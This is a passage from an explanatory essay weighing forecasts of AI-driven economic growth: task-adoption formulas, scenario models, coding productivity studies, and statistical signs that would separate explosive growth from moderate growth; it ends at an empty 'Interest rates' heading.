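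Thorstad is right that automation doesn't abolish diminishing returns, but r already accounts for them. Software research has become harder, but some estimates of r are still above 1. His point is stronger against people who assume that a high r will last. The philosopher David Chalmers argued that small increases in design ability produce much better machines, citing Alan Turing's invention of the computer. Thorstad replies that a single case from the beginning of a field can't show what happens after researchers have made the easy discoveries. Ord reaches a similar conclusion mathematically. Measurements over a limited period can neither confirm nor rule out an explosion, because returns could rise or fall later.

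Another of Thorstad's arguments is weaker. He notes that exponential growth in computing power has produced only linear gains in chess ratings and other measures. But Ord points out that chess ratings are logarithmic. Each additional 400 points multiplies a player's odds of winning by ten, so a linear rise in rating means exponential growth in the odds.

### Exponential growth or a delay

If the number of chips and human researchers were fixed, progress would be exactly exponential only by coincidence. A shortage can keep progress exponential for a long time only if the scarce input grows at a steady percentage rate.

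Chips are the best candidate for a limit on automated research. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that the world's stock of AI computing power grows about 3.3-fold a year. If thinking is a poor substitute for experiments, research effort can't grow much faster than that for long, and AI progress has to follow chip production. Progress would then be no faster than exponential unless AI earned enough money to make chip production accelerate too. A minimum time between generations of AI would have the same effect if each generation brought the same percentage gain, although the exponential growth could be very fast. Limits on parallel work would do so only if coordination improved just fast enough to offset the growing difficulty of research.

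Automated research may still need people for some steps, and it may run short of easy improvements. Both problems would mostly delay acceleration, because each better model can take over more steps and find harder improvements. They would become lasting limits if some essential steps always needed people, or if the remaining improvements became scarce faster than AI improved. Progress would then fall back toward the rate human researchers can sustain.

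The feedback from better AI to AI research currently seems too weak to accelerate progress without more chips or people. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that such acceleration would require each one-point gain on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks, to raise AI research productivity by at least 15 percent. Since coding agents arrived, the increase has been about 9 percent per point, and it has been rising. The calculation is rough, and progress could become very fast without crossing the threshold. Ord notes that a constant tenfold speed-up would bring a decade of progress every year without further acceleration.

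## How adoption turns AI capability into GDP

Even a tenfold speed-up in AI research would raise GDP only as fast as firms put the results to use. A firm has to find work that AI can do, decide the change is worth the trouble, and then save money or sell more. Cautious forecasts of AI's effect on growth mostly multiply estimates for each of these steps.

### The share of work times the saving

Suppose contract review accounts for 1 percent of all costs in the economy, and AI makes half of the reviews 40 percent cheaper. The economy can then produce the same output with about 0.2 percent fewer resources, so TFP rises by about 0.2 percent. The economist Charles Hulten showed in 1978 that one can simply add up such savings across an efficient economy, as long as they are small. For AI, the sum becomes

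TFP gain ≈ tasks AI could do × share on which firms use it × cost saving × labor's share of costs

Labor's share is in the formula because the saving applies to people's work, and not to the buildings and equipment they use.

The MIT Stone Center lists the inputs that Acemoglu, and separately Aghion and Bunel, chose in 2024, alongside those in the three scenarios for 2030 from Anthropic's research institute.

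| | Acemoglu | Aghion and Bunel | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks AI could do | 20% | 60% | 20% | 30% | 50% |
| Share on which firms use it | 23% | 50% | 20% | 40% | 60% |
| Cost saving | 27% | 40% | 26% | 36% | 55% |
| Labor's share | 53.5% | 57% | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| TFP gain | 0.66% | 6.8% | 0.7% | 3.1% | 13.4% |
| Period | 10 years | 10 years | 6 years | 6 years | 6 years |

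The three scenarios use the logarithm of the cost reduction (0.30, 0.45 and 0.80), so their gains are larger than the product of the percentages.

Aghion and Bunel estimate a gain ten times as large as Acemoglu's because they assume three times as many suitable tasks, about twice the adoption and one and a half times the saving, and these differences multiply. Spread over ten years, their gain adds 0.68 percentage points to annual growth, while Acemoglu's adds 0.07.

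AI Frontiers' *The Quadrillion-Dollar Disagreement on AI and the Economy* (2026) traces Acemoglu's caution to a distinction between easy and hard tasks. An easy task, such as transcribing a recording, has a clear measure of success and a simple way to achieve it. Hard tasks, such as finding the cause of a patient's cough or teaching a class of teenagers, depend on context, and it may take a long time to learn whether someone did them well. Acemoglu expects AI to do no better than an average person at hard tasks because, in his view, it can only imitate people. Anton Korinek thinks that tasks vary continuously in difficulty and that AI will keep progressing to harder ones.

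Aghion and Bunel start from estimates of the tasks that GPT-4 could do with supporting software. *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026) gives Aghion and Bunel's full range as 0.5 to 1.3 percentage points of TFP growth a year, and says they expect the gains to be temporary unless AI also automates the production of ideas.

### Which inputs are out of date

Korinek and colleagues base their three scenarios on measurements from around mid-2026. They use the share of working time spent on tasks for which people already make significant use of Claude, Anthropic's AI assistant, as their measure of the share of tasks AI could do. Tasks where Claude only helps a person count half. The result is 14 percent for the whole economy, 22 percent for office and professional work, and 1 percent for all other work.

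Acemoglu allowed 20 percent for a whole decade. That is very probably too low, because use of one company's product had reached 14 percent by late 2025, when Anthropic collected the data. Aghion and Bunel's 60 percent would cover nearly all office and professional work, which employs 62 percent of American workers.

Acemoglu's estimate of the cost saving, 27 percent, has held up better. Field trials and experience at leading firms support a saving of 26 to 36 percent in mid-2026, so his figure is near the bottom of the range and Aghion and Bunel's 40 percent is just above it. An estimate from conversations with Claude implies a saving of about 80 percent, but Korinek and colleagues rely on the trials because they measure all-in gains.

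Evidence from 2026 hasn't superseded the adoption figures from late 2025, when 18 percent of US firms used AI. These firms employed 32 percent of workers. Most used AI for only a few tasks, and not every time those tasks came up, so Korinek and colleagues put adoption at 10 percent. This is less than half of what Acemoglu expected by the end of his ten-year forecast.

AI took part in about 1.4 percent of the economy's work in mid-2026 (14 percent times 10 percent). Acemoglu's inputs imply 4.6 percent after a decade, and Aghion and Bunel's imply 30 percent. With a mid-range cost saving, the formula gives a TFP gain of about 0.3 percent so far, nearly half of Acemoglu's ten-year total, so his forecast now looks too low. Whether Aghion and Bunel's forecast proves right depends mainly on adoption.

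### The Anthropic Institute's three scenarios

Korinek and colleagues put the formula inside a model of the whole economy, with an elasticity of substitution between tasks (σ) of 0.5. AI affects only "cognitive" occupations (management, professional, sales and office jobs). It either helps a worker do a task or does the task alone, in which case the pay for that task goes to the owners of capital. In the three scenarios, AI does the task alone in 50, 75 and 90 percent of cases. Workers who lose their jobs look for new ones, mostly outside cognitive work, and many take a long time to find one.

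| In 2030 | Without AI | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDP, relative to no AI | – | +1.6% | +8.3% | +32% |
| GDP growth per year | 2.0% | 2.4% | 5.4% | 15.4% |
| Capital, relative to no AI | – | +2.3% | +13.8% | +56% |
| Cognitive wages, relative to no AI | – | +0.4% | −0.3% | −11.5% |
| Other wages, relative to no AI | – | +1.1% | +5.9% | +34% |
| Unemployment | 3.8% | 3.9% | 4.6% | 11.9% |

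GDP rises by much more than TFP because firms also buy more capital. In the substantial scenario, higher TFP accounts for about 3 percentage points of the 8.3 percent gain in GDP, and extra capital accounts for most of the rest. Anyone who reads a TFP forecast as a GDP forecast will therefore underestimate the gain.

The capital is also the hardest part of the extreme scenario to believe. Capital in the model is worth 3.5 years of output, so 56 percent more of it costs about two years of GDP. Building this between mid-2026 and 2030 would take roughly half of everything the country produces, on top of normal investment. Korinek and colleagues assume that capital can grow faster than past saving rates would allow, because investors around the world finance AI chips and data centers, and builders can finish them in a year or two. The GDP gain falls from 32 to 21 percent if capital is much harder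 to raise, and rises to 43 percent if it is available without limit at today's rate of return. The true requirement may be smaller, since the model treats chips like buildings. Chips wear out much sooner, so the same yearly spending on AI supports a smaller stock of them.

The extreme scenario's 15 percent growth comes almost entirely from firms adopting AI. By 2030, faster research has made the economy's stock of ideas only 0.6 percent larger. Adoption can't rise above 100 percent, so this growth has to end unless AI keeps getting cheaper or starts doing physical work. According to the model's equations, output would be about 3.6 times its level without AI if AI did all cognitive work at the extreme scenario's cost saving, capital were plentiful and every displaced worker had a new job. The weak-link formula gave only 1.5 for infinitely productive cognitive work at the same σ because it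 left out the new capital and the new jobs. At 15 percent growth, output could reach the higher level about seven years after 2030. This would be a very large but one-time rise in the level of output.

Several omissions lower the model's growth estimates. Each scenario assumes how fast AI improves, so research doesn't make AI better in the model. The model includes no advances in robotics, which is the main reason its scenarios stop at 2030. Machines also get no better at the tasks they did before 2024. Without these feedbacks, the model can't produce a singularity, whatever the inputs. Another omission raises the estimates. The model leaves out the drop in spending by people who lose their jobs, and the resulting slump could eliminate more jobs.

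Korinek and colleagues also surveyed 10,980 US adults in August 2026 to find out which scenario the public expects. They asked when AI would do eight tasks as well as a skilled professional, how often people would use it for such tasks, how much time it would save, whether it would work alone, and how long a displaced worker would need to find a new kind of job. The median respondent expected that AI would manage six of the eight tasks by 2030, that people would use it for 40 percent of the work it could do, and that it would cut the time tasks take by about a third. When each person's answers were put into the model, the median result was growth of 5.3 percent in 2030, close to the substantial scenario, and the middle half of results ranged from 3 to 10 percent. About 30 percent of respondents expected AI to save no time, even on tasks that suit it, while 49 percent expected it to cut the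 time at least in half.

### Electric motors, computers and the speed of adoption

The first factory owners to buy electric motors often replaced the steam engine with one large motor and left everything else unchanged, including the shafts and belts that carried power to every machine. In the standard account, by the economic historian Paul David, the large gains came decades later, when each machine had its own small motor and owners could arrange the factory around the flow of materials. This often required new buildings, even though the old ones still worked.

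Computers followed a similar course. Firms bought them long before reorganizing work around them, and US productivity growth did not pick up until the late 1990s. According to AI Frontiers, electricity took 40 years to integrate and computers took 20.

The three scenarios can be compared with these precedents. Korinek and colleagues assume that adoption follows an S-curve. Their inputs imply the following times for firms to go from using AI on 10 percent of suitable tasks to using it on 90 percent:

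| Scenario | Time from 10% to 90% adoption |
|---|---|
| Modest | 19 years |
| Substantial | 9 years |
| Extreme | 6 years |

In the modest scenario, AI therefore spreads about as fast as computers did, and in the extreme scenario about three times as fast.

The speed of adoption has a direct effect on growth. On an S-curve, the fastest year adds approximately

peak addition to growth ≈ 1.1 × ln(1 + total gain) / years from 10% to 90% adoption

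If a technology eventually raises output by 50 percent, it adds at most 1.1 percentage points to annual growth when adoption takes 40 years, 2.2 points when it takes 20, and 7.4 points when it takes 6. An economist and a technologist could therefore agree about what AI can do and how much it will eventually raise output, but disagree about whether growth will reach double digits because they expect adoption to take different amounts of time.

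Programmers have adopted AI at about the pace of the extreme scenario. Complexity Science Hub's *AI is already writing almost one-third of new software code* reports that the share of new US code written with AI rose from 5 percent in 2022 to 29 percent in early 2025. At that rate, going from 10 to 90 percent would take about six years. But the share in China was only 12 percent, even though programming is one of the easiest jobs in which to adopt AI. The work is already on a computer, programmers like new tools, and mistakes can often be undone.

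AI is harder to adopt in hospitals. Before a hospital can rely on AI to read scans, regulators have to approve it, insurers have to agree to pay for it, and someone has to be liable when it misses a tumor. AI Frontiers also describes the opposite view, that AI could speed up its own adoption by handling compliance work and applications for approval. AI could plausibly speed up the paperwork, but approval would still have to wait for licensing boards to meet.

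### More code, but not much more software

The best evidence on what happens between a task and a finished product comes from programming. *The Effects of Generative AI on High-Skilled Work* (Cui, Demirer and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments in which randomly selected developers at Microsoft, Accenture and another large company received an assistant that suggested code as they typed. Across 4,867 developers, the assistant raised the number of completed tasks by 26 percent, with a standard error of 10 percentage points.

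Later tools had much larger effects. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) followed more than 100,000 developers on the code-sharing site GitHub and compared those who adopted AI tools with similar developers. The number of commits, which are changes a developer saves to a project, rose by 40 percent with tools that complete code, by 140 percent once developers also had agents that work alongside them, and by 180 percent with agents that work on their own.

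The gains shrank at each later stage of the work:

| Stage | Increase with AI |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 741% |
| Commits | 180% |
| Pull requests (proposed changes for others to review) | 65% |
| Projects | 50% |
| Releases | 20 to 30% |

LeadDev, a trade publication, reports the figures for lines of code and pull requests, and a 20 percent rise in releases. MIT Sloan reports rises of 50 percent in projects and 30 percent in releases. Demirer and colleagues found moderately more new apps in four large app stores, but no increase in total app usage.

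They attribute the losses to weak links, because people still have to decide what to build, review the code and release it. They estimate that σ between AI and human effort is 0.25, lower than the 0.3 that Jones and Tonetti prefer for tasks in general. If coding is one task and the rest of the work on a release is another, a σ of 0.25 means that even an unlimited amount of coding would have raised releases by only about 33 percent. Developers in the study had already gained most of that, at least by MIT Sloan's figure. Further gains would have to come from AI that also does the reviewing, testing and planning.

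These studies are strong evidence against treating a gain on one task as a gain in output. They are weaker evidence about how long the gap between the two will last, because the tools changed quickly during the period they cover and companies had little time to change anything else.

### Five assumptions behind double-digit growth

Moll and Imas list five assumptions that they think must all hold for AI to bring double-digit growth within 10 to 15 years, and they doubt each one. But some of the assumptions are much more necessary than others.

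**Automation is fast and economy-wide.** Speed matters more here than breadth. The extreme scenario reaches 15 percent growth with AI involved in 30 percent of the economy's work and no automation of physical work. In Epoch AI's GATE model, Potlogea and Ho found that growth could pass 20 percent at a similar level of automation. Both results depend on enormous investment. AI's share of all work would have to rise about 21-fold in three and a half years, from 1.4 percent to 30 percent by 2030. Adoption among programmers shows that this pace is possible in one occupation, but most others show no sign of it yet.

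**People keep spending heavily on what machines make.** If automated industries grow by 30 percent a year and the rest of the economy by 2 percent, GDP growth stays above 10 percent only while automated industries receive at least 29 percent of all spending. Baumol's cost disease tends to shrink that share. Moll and Imas expect spending to move toward messy jobs that resist automation, scarce physical inputs and "relational" goods. Imas said on the Dwarkesh Podcast that a good is relational when a human's involvement is part of its value, as it might be for a live concert or therapy.

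This is their strongest objection, and the app stores offer some support for it, since more apps did not lead people to use apps more. But firms, as well as households, buy things that machines can make, and their spending on data centers, power stations and robot factories could keep the automated share high for as long as the building continued.

**Someone buys the output, and firms invest to produce it.** Martin Ford, quoted in *Can advanced AI lead to negative economic growth?*, argues that a mass-market economy must decline under full automation because the people who lose their wages are also the ones who buy the products. But in the extreme scenario, total labor income is almost exactly what it would have been without AI, and income from capital is 81 percent higher. Workers as a group could buy as much as they could without AI, though those in cognitive jobs would earn 31 percent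 less in total. The rest of demand depends on whether the owners of capital spend or invest their gains. If they did neither, the economy would fall into a slump, which governments and central banks have ways to fight. The more serious doubt is whether firms would invest enough, given how much new capital the scenario needs.

**No AI-driven cyberattack destroys much economic value.** This condition is less demanding than it sounds, because even an attack that stopped the entire US economy for a week would cost about 2 percent of the year's output, enough to lower growth from 12 to 10 percent for one year. Most attacks would do far less damage. Fear of attacks could matter more than the attacks if it led banks, hospitals and power companies to delay using AI.

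**Growth can reach 15 percent for a few years without explosive technological growth from automated research.** In the extreme scenario, research adds almost nothing by 2030. The scenario does assume that AI itself gets much better, and Korinek and colleagues say this assumption already includes any gains from AI improving itself. Once firms have adopted AI everywhere they can, rapid growth can continue only if AI automates research.

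So of the five conditions, double-digit growth needs only fast adoption, a great deal of investment and continued spending on what machines produce. A long list of requirements can also make an outcome seem less likely than it is, because meeting one can make others more likely. If AI spread quickly and made money, investment would follow, and some of it would pay for research. The chance of all five being true is therefore higher than the 8 percent it would be for independent conditions that are each 60 percent likely.

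Moll's wager suggests how confident he is. Under the *Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth* (2026), he pays the philosopher William MacAskill $40,000 if US real GDP per person rises at least 15 percent within a year by the end of 2033, and receives $10,000 otherwise. The new level must be 15 percent above the previous peak, so a rebound from a recession doesn't count. At these odds, both sides break even if the chance of such growth is 20 percent. The bet won't settle the whole argument, since growth of 12 percent would win Moll the money but contradict his view that anything above 10 percent is extremely unlikely.

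### What economists expect if AI improves rapidly

Most economists expect even less growth than Moll and Imas's baseline of 4 to 5 percent. Between October 2025 and February 2026, Karger and colleagues surveyed five groups: economists, employees of AI companies, AI policy researchers, people with a record of very accurate forecasts, and the general public. The median forecast in every group was annual growth of about 2.5 percent. Government agencies and private forecasters typically expect 2.0 percent in the medium run and 1.7 percent in the long run.

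Respondents also made forecasts for three levels of AI capability in 2030. In the "rapid" case, AI surpasses people at most cognitive and physical tasks, can run a company as well as a competent chief executive, and controls robots that can work in any home or factory. It does all this as cheaply and reliably as people do today. Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, a summary of the survey, reports that economists gave this case a 14 percent chance. Their median forecast for this case was that growth would reach 3.5 percent a year by 2050. They also expected the share of adults who work or look for work to fall from about 62 to 55 percent in this case.

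Annual growth of 3.5 percent would make the economy 25 percent larger in 2050 than growth of 2.5 percent would. But 3.5 percent is slower than growth in some past decades, and surprisingly low for a world in which machines can do most jobs at the same cost as people. Economists explained their forecasts by citing the decades that earlier technologies took to raise productivity, shortages of energy and chips, aging populations, and political conflict. Slow adoption can't be the whole reason, because in this scenario the technology arrives 20 years before 2050, and computers took about that long to raise productivity. The forecast also requires weak links that severely limit output, heavy regulation, or a persistent shortage of capital. Some respondents may have doubted that AI as capable as the survey described would exist.

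In the rapid case, the economists' 80 percent range for growth in 2050 was wide, from 1 to 7 percent. They considered growth above 7 percent possible but unlikely.

Karger and colleagues found that experts' long-run growth forecasts differed mostly because experts disagreed about what very capable AI would do to the economy. Tom Cunningham had argued that people disagree about AI and growth mainly because they disagree about how fast AI will improve. The survey's finding implies that further AI progress would have a limited effect on economists' forecasts. After the survey closed, Anthropic reported a sharp rise in how much of its own research AI completes, and economists might now put the chance of rapid AI progress above the survey's 14 percent. But even if they became certain of it, their median growth forecast for 2050 would rise by only about one percentage point.

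The public's answers about growth depend heavily on how researchers ask the question. When Karger and colleagues asked directly about GDP growth, the median member of the public said about 2.5 percent. When Korinek and colleagues asked about tasks, AI use and time saved, the public's answers implied growth more than twice as high. The surveys were more than five months apart, and the second figure depends on a model that assumes firms can raise capital easily. Still, many people seem to hold beliefs about AI at work that don't fit their beliefs about growth. They named a lower growth rate than their expectations about AI imply, whereas Moll and Imas suspect that people tend to name rates that are too high.

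## Observations that would separate the two views

Growth forecasts for 2030 range from about 2 percent to more than 15, yet most data from 2026 fit both ends of that range. People who expect explosive growth usually expect it to start slowly, so growth of 2 or 3 percent today doesn't prove them wrong. Nor would one year of faster growth refute most skeptics, who think AI will add something to growth. The most useful observations are those that the two sides would predict differently and that can be made before growth reaches double digits.

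### Output and productivity in 2026

The Bureau of Economic Analysis, which compiles the official US growth figures, estimates in *GDP (Second Estimate) and Corporate Profits, 3rd Quarter 2026* (2026) that real GDP grew at an annual rate of 4.3 percent in the third quarter, up from 2.2 percent in the second. An annual rate shows how much the economy would grow if the quarter's pace lasted a year, so output rose by about 1.1 percent in those three months. A separate measure, which adds up incomes instead of spending, grew at an annual rate of 4.4 percent.

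Quarterly growth is too erratic for a single quarter to reveal a new trend. *U.S. economy grew at rapid 4.3% pace in third quarter* (Brown, 2026) reports growth of 0.1 percent in the first quarter of 2025, 4 percent in the second and 0.2 percent in the fourth. BEA's estimate for the third quarter of 2026 rose from 3.4 to 4.3 percent within a month. *Upward Revision in GDP, “Core GDP”* (Chinn, 2026) reports an estimate of 2.9 percent for the fourth quarter.

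Labor productivity, or output per hour of work, is a better test because it leaves out growth from people working more hours. If AI were already transforming the economy, productivity growth should be well above its historical average. *Productivity and Costs* (2026), from the Bureau of Labor Statistics, reports that productivity outside farming and government grew at an annual rate of 4.9 percent in the third quarter, the fastest since 2020. Over the past year it grew by 2.4 percent. Since the end of 2019 it has grown by 2.3 percent a year, compared with 1.5 percent between 2007 and 2019 and 2.2 percent since 1947.

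Productivity growth has therefore recovered from a weak period and is now close to its long-run average. It also varies widely across the economy. Over the past year, productivity rose by 5.0 percent in nonfinancial corporations and fell by 0.1 percent in manufacturing.

Early data can lead people to announce a break from past growth too soon. Fortune (2026) reported in February that the economist Erik Brynjolfsson put productivity growth in 2025 at about 2.7 percent, nearly double the average of the previous decade, and saw AI's benefits arriving. At the time, forecasters expected output to have grown at an annual rate of 3.7 percent in the fourth quarter of 2025. The official figure is now 0.2 percent, so output at the end of the year was almost 1 percent lower than they expected. Brynjolfsson may still be right that productivity is rising, but 2025 is weaker evidence for it than it first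 seemed.

### How long a break takes to detect

Annual US growth varies by about 2 percentage points around its average. If we average n years of data, the random variation shrinks to about 2/√n points. Statisticians commonly want a change to be at least twice as large as this before they treat it as real, which gives

years of data needed ≈ (2 × 2 / change in average growth)²

| Change in average growth | Years of data needed |
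|---|---|
| 0.5 points | 64 |
| 1 point | 16 |
| 2 points | 4 |
| 3 points | about 2 |
| 13 points (from 2 to 15 percent) | 1 |

A year of 15 percent growth would be obvious without a statistical test, unless it followed a deep recession. Acemoglu forecasts 0.07 extra percentage points of growth a year, which would take more than 3,000 years of GDP data to confirm. Productivity growth since 2019 has been 0.8 points faster than in the previous business cycle. If productivity growth varies about as much as GDP growth, confirming that difference would take 25 years of data, and we have almost seven.

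The table overstates the chance of detecting a change, because its figures depend on knowing the old average and the date of the break in advance. Even with that knowledge, a true change of 2 points has only a 50 percent chance of passing the test after four years, and about an 84 percent chance after nine.

The 4 to 5 percent growth that Moll and Imas consider reasonable would be a large break from past growth, and would probably take several years to establish. During those years, nobody could tell from GDP alone whether growth would level off at 5 percent or keep rising to 30 percent.

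GDP data can refute the skeptics quickly, but can refute the optimists only if they give dates. Musk predicted double-digit growth by mid-2027, so the data will show within a few months of that date whether he was right. If an optimist instead predicts that growth will explode once AI can do all human work, GDP data can't test the prediction until AI can do that work.

### A building boom or higher productivity

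Spending on data centers adds to GDP while companies are building them, whether or not anyone later makes good use of them. Skeptics and optimists both expect such a boom when companies are enthusiastic about AI, but they disagree about whether a lasting rise in productivity will follow.

In *The AI Boom's Two Engines* (Furman, 2026), the economist Jason Furman used the Federal Reserve's main model of the US economy to estimate the size of the AI boom. He put spending on data centers and the computers and communications equipment that fill them at about 2.5 percent of GDP, or $840 billion a year. He counted only the spending above its 2015 to 2022 trend, which had reached 1.3 percent of GDP by the third quarter of 2026, and compared the actual economy with a simulated one without that extra spending.

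The buildout had raised GDP by only about 0.3 percent, because Furman assumes that 75 percent of the extra spending goes to imports, which GDP doesn't count. Rising share prices during the boom also made households richer and more willing to spend, which brings the total effect to about 0.6 percent. The extra spending began in mid-2024, so the total effect is less than 0.3 percentage points of growth a year. In the model, if the boom ended and the share gains disappeared, growth would fall by about half a percentage point in the next year.

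These estimates are good for tracing where the money went, but they can't show whether the data centers will pay off, because Furman left AI's effect on productivity out of the simulation. He believes a small productivity gain has begun but calls the signs "debatable".

Comparing industries is one way to look for that gain. If AI is raising productivity, it should do so first in the industries that use it most, and their lead over other industries should widen. In *The AI Buildout and the Economy*, a note by Federal Reserve staff, Soto, Thieu and Allen (2026) found faster productivity growth in information, finance and professional services than in industries less exposed to AI, such as construction and hospitality. But the trends in all three groups of industries they compared had stayed fairly consistent, so the difference probably has older causes. They conclude that the economy is still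 in a "buildout phase".

A widening productivity gap between industries that use AI heavily and those that don't would be better evidence of an AI effect than a rise in total productivity, since recessions and recoveries affect many industries at once. It still wouldn't show that explosive growth was coming, because the same gap would appear if tasks AI can't speed up were holding back overall growth, with rapid gains in a few industries and little change elsewhere.

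### What GDP leaves out

AI could be making people better off in ways that GDP doesn't record. Suppose someone uses a free chatbot to write a will instead of paying a lawyer $500, then spends the $500 on a weekend away. GDP counts the weekend but not the will, so it is the same as if they had paid the lawyer, even though they now have both.

Paid services cause a different problem, because statisticians calculate real output by dividing spending by a price index. If a $20 subscription does twice as much work as it did last year, its price per unit of work has halved, and real output has doubled. A statistician who sees only that the subscription still costs $20 records no growth. Even the price per token, the unit in which developers usually sell AI, is a poor guide. Soto and colleagues point out that a better model may cost more per token but need fewer tokens for the same task.

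If people spent 1 percent of GDP on AI services and statisticians missed a yearly halving of the services' true price, they would understate growth by about 0.7 percentage points a year, ten times the effect Acemoglu expects. But to report 2 percent growth when the true rate was 15 percent, they would have to make the same mistake on nearly a fifth of all spending. Unmeasured benefits could therefore hide a moderate acceleration but probably not an explosive one, especially if the explosion included robots, factories and power stations.

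Errors in measuring what businesses buy are partly offset elsewhere in the statistics. If a bank's AI system is better than the statistics show, the bank produces more with what looks like the same equipment, so the gain appears in the bank's productivity. This offset fails when statisticians also mismeasure the bank's output. That is a real risk because they often infer the output of services from revenue, which falls when competition forces firms to pass their savings on to customers.

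Timing can hide gains too. Staff at a company that adopts AI may spend a year redesigning how they work. Official statistics count their hours but mostly leave out the new procedures they create, so measured productivity falls at first and rises later. Economists call this the productivity J-curve. Because of it, low productivity figures for 2026 would be weak evidence that AI has failed, but the J-curve is not a good reason to expect explosive growth either, since almost any disappointing figure would fit the early part of the curve.

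GDP can also make growth look better than it is. It includes spending to replace worn-out equipment, and AI chips last only a few years. An economy that had to replace a huge stock of chips every four years could have less left over for people to consume than its high GDP suggests.

### Nordhaus's six tests

In *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?* (2021), William Nordhaus looked for signs that should appear before growth explodes. In his model, the number of workers stays the same, capital becomes 10 percent more effective every year, and the elasticity of substitution (σ) between capital and labor is 1.25. Growth accelerates in this model even though the pace of innovation never changes, because capital gradually takes over production.

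The speed of that takeover follows from

growth of (capital's share / labor's share) = ((σ − 1) / σ) × growth of effective capital per worker

Suppose the amount of capital per worker also grows by 3 percent a year, so that effective capital grows by 13 percent. The ratio of capital's share of income to labor's then grows by 2.6 percent a year. If capital's share starts at 40 percent, it reaches 80 percent after about 70 years. Nordhaus's simulated economy passes 20 percent growth, his threshold for the singularity, at about that point.

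The Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Tracking the economic singularity* updates three of Nordhaus's tests and adds others. The table compares Nordhaus's results with recent figures from that tracker, the BLS and Furman.

| Sign of an approaching singularity | Nordhaus's result | Reading in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| σ between capital and labor is above 1 | Unclear, probably close to 1 | No regular estimate |
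| Productivity growth is rising | No, it had slowed | 2.4% over the past year, near the long-run average |
| Capital's share of income is rising | Yes, and on course for 80% around 2100 | 47.3% of business output, the highest since 1947 |
| Capital is growing ever faster relative to output | No, the ratio was slowly falling | Business investment is at its highest share of GDP since 1982 |
| Computers and software make up more of all capital | Yes, but more than a century from dominating | Information equipment's share of all equipment is back to its level of the early 2000s |
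| Official statistics miss rapid productivity growth | No | No regular estimate |

The most dramatic new reading is capital's share. BLS reports that workers received 52.7 percent of output in the nonfarm business sector in the third quarter, the lowest share on record, which leaves 47.3 percent for capital. The workers' share is lower than the usual figure of about 60 percent because it covers only part of the economy. Nordhaus found that capital's share had risen by 0.47 percentage points a year since 2000. At that rate it would reach 80 percent in about 70 years, so the singularity would still arrive near the end of the century.

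The record doesn't have to come from automation. Profits per unit of output at nonfinancial corporations rose by 18.7 percent over the past year, and higher profit margins raise capital's share whatever causes them. The speed of the change is more informative. In the "extreme" scenario from Anthropic's research institute, labor's share falls by 15 percentage points by 2030, or several points a year. If labor's share fell that fast for two or three years without a recession, ordinary variation would not explain it well. But if weak links make automated work very cheap, capital's share could stop rising well before explosive growth began.

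The ratio of capital to output may be a misleading test. Nordhaus's model predicts that the ratio will rise, but the Stanford researchers leave this test out because each unit of capital would eventually produce much more in an automated economy, which would make the ratio fall.

Investment is easier to interpret because explosive growth would require a lot of it. According to Furman, private investment excluding data centers and their equipment has fallen from 16.8 percent of GDP in 2023 and 2024 to 16.1 percent. Adding the AI-related 2.5 percent brings the total to roughly 19 percent. In the AK model, a saving rate of 20 percent gave growth of only 3 percent a year at a capital-output ratio of 2.5. So far companies have mostly shifted investment toward AI without raising the total much. A rise to 30 or 40 percent of GDP would be strong evidence that investors expected very fast growth,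 though they could still be wrong.

Falling prices for computing power do little to separate the two views. Soto and colleagues find that the cost of leading AI chips per unit of computing has fallen steeply in recent years, but this continues a decades-long trend during which GDP grew at 2 percent. Memory is becoming a tighter constraint, and a long shortage would slow AI's spread. A steep fall in the price of robots, power stations and buildings would be more surprising, because producing them takes far more of the physical work that machines have yet to take over.

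Several people have objected to Nordhaus's approach. A participant in the online forum discussion *Are we approaching the singularity?* argued that his tests use a small amount of short-term data and a model that makes strong assumptions about how technology changes. Robin Hanson took the results more seriously, noting in *Failed Singularity Model* that the data contradict four of the model's six predictions. Both points can be right. The results count against the gradual transition that Nordhaus modeled, in which familiar capital slowly replaces workers. They are much weaker evidence against a sudden improvement in what machines can do, which could raise σ or the pace of automation within a few years. A forecast for 2100 based on the recent rise in capital's share also extrapolates a trend, and AI could break that trend as easily as the one in GDP.

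### Stanford's wider set of signs

On 1 July 2026, the Stanford tracker rated six of its 12 indicators as neutral, four as mild evidence of transformation and two as strong evidence. The neutral indicators included growth in output and productivity. The two rated as strong evidence were capital's share of income and the share of software and research in business assets. The researchers saw no decisive evidence of transformation.

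Even a "strong" rating doesn't necessarily show that an indicator has departed from its earlier trend. The method fits a trend to data from before 2020 and simulates how much each indicator might vary by chance. It then compares recent readings with simulations centered on the trend's value in 2010, so a series that keeps rising at its old rate can eventually earn a "strong" rating. The tracker describes both of its strong indicators as continuing their historical upward trends. A slow transformation would look like this, but the continued trends aren't evidence that AI has changed anything.

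One of the tracker's less familiar measures relates more closely to the conditions for explosive growth. It is the fraction of a product's price that goes to capital across the whole supply chain. When someone buys a computer, part of the price pays the manufacturer's workers, part goes to the owners of its factories, and the rest goes to suppliers, who divide it in the same way. If capital's share reached 100 percent for the machines that make other machines, those machines could reproduce without human work, as in the AK model.

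For electronics, this fraction has been flat or slightly falling. The highest fraction among all industries is below the peak it reached earlier this century. Skeptics would expect these trends. Optimists would expect the fraction to rise before total output does, because a small automated sector could grow quickly while the rest of the economy stayed the same. A steady climb toward 100 percent in electronics or robotics would be one of the best early warnings, though it wouldn't show how quickly the machines could multiply.

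Electricity generation provides another check, one that free services don't distort. Binder expects it to double in about four years at the start of an industrial explosion, or grow almost 19 percent a year. The Stanford researchers see only a slight increase in the growth of electricity generation and nothing unusual in total energy use. AI confined to software and offices could raise GDP with much less power, so this is a test of the robot economy more than of growth in general.

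The job market has also changed little. Soto and colleagues report moderate unemployment and early evidence that AI is slowing the hiring of younger workers more than it is causing layoffs. High unemployment, as in the Anthropic institute's extreme scenario, would suggest that AI was displacing people quickly, though an ordinary recession could produce the same figure. It also wouldn't show that output was growing quickly.

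### Interest rates

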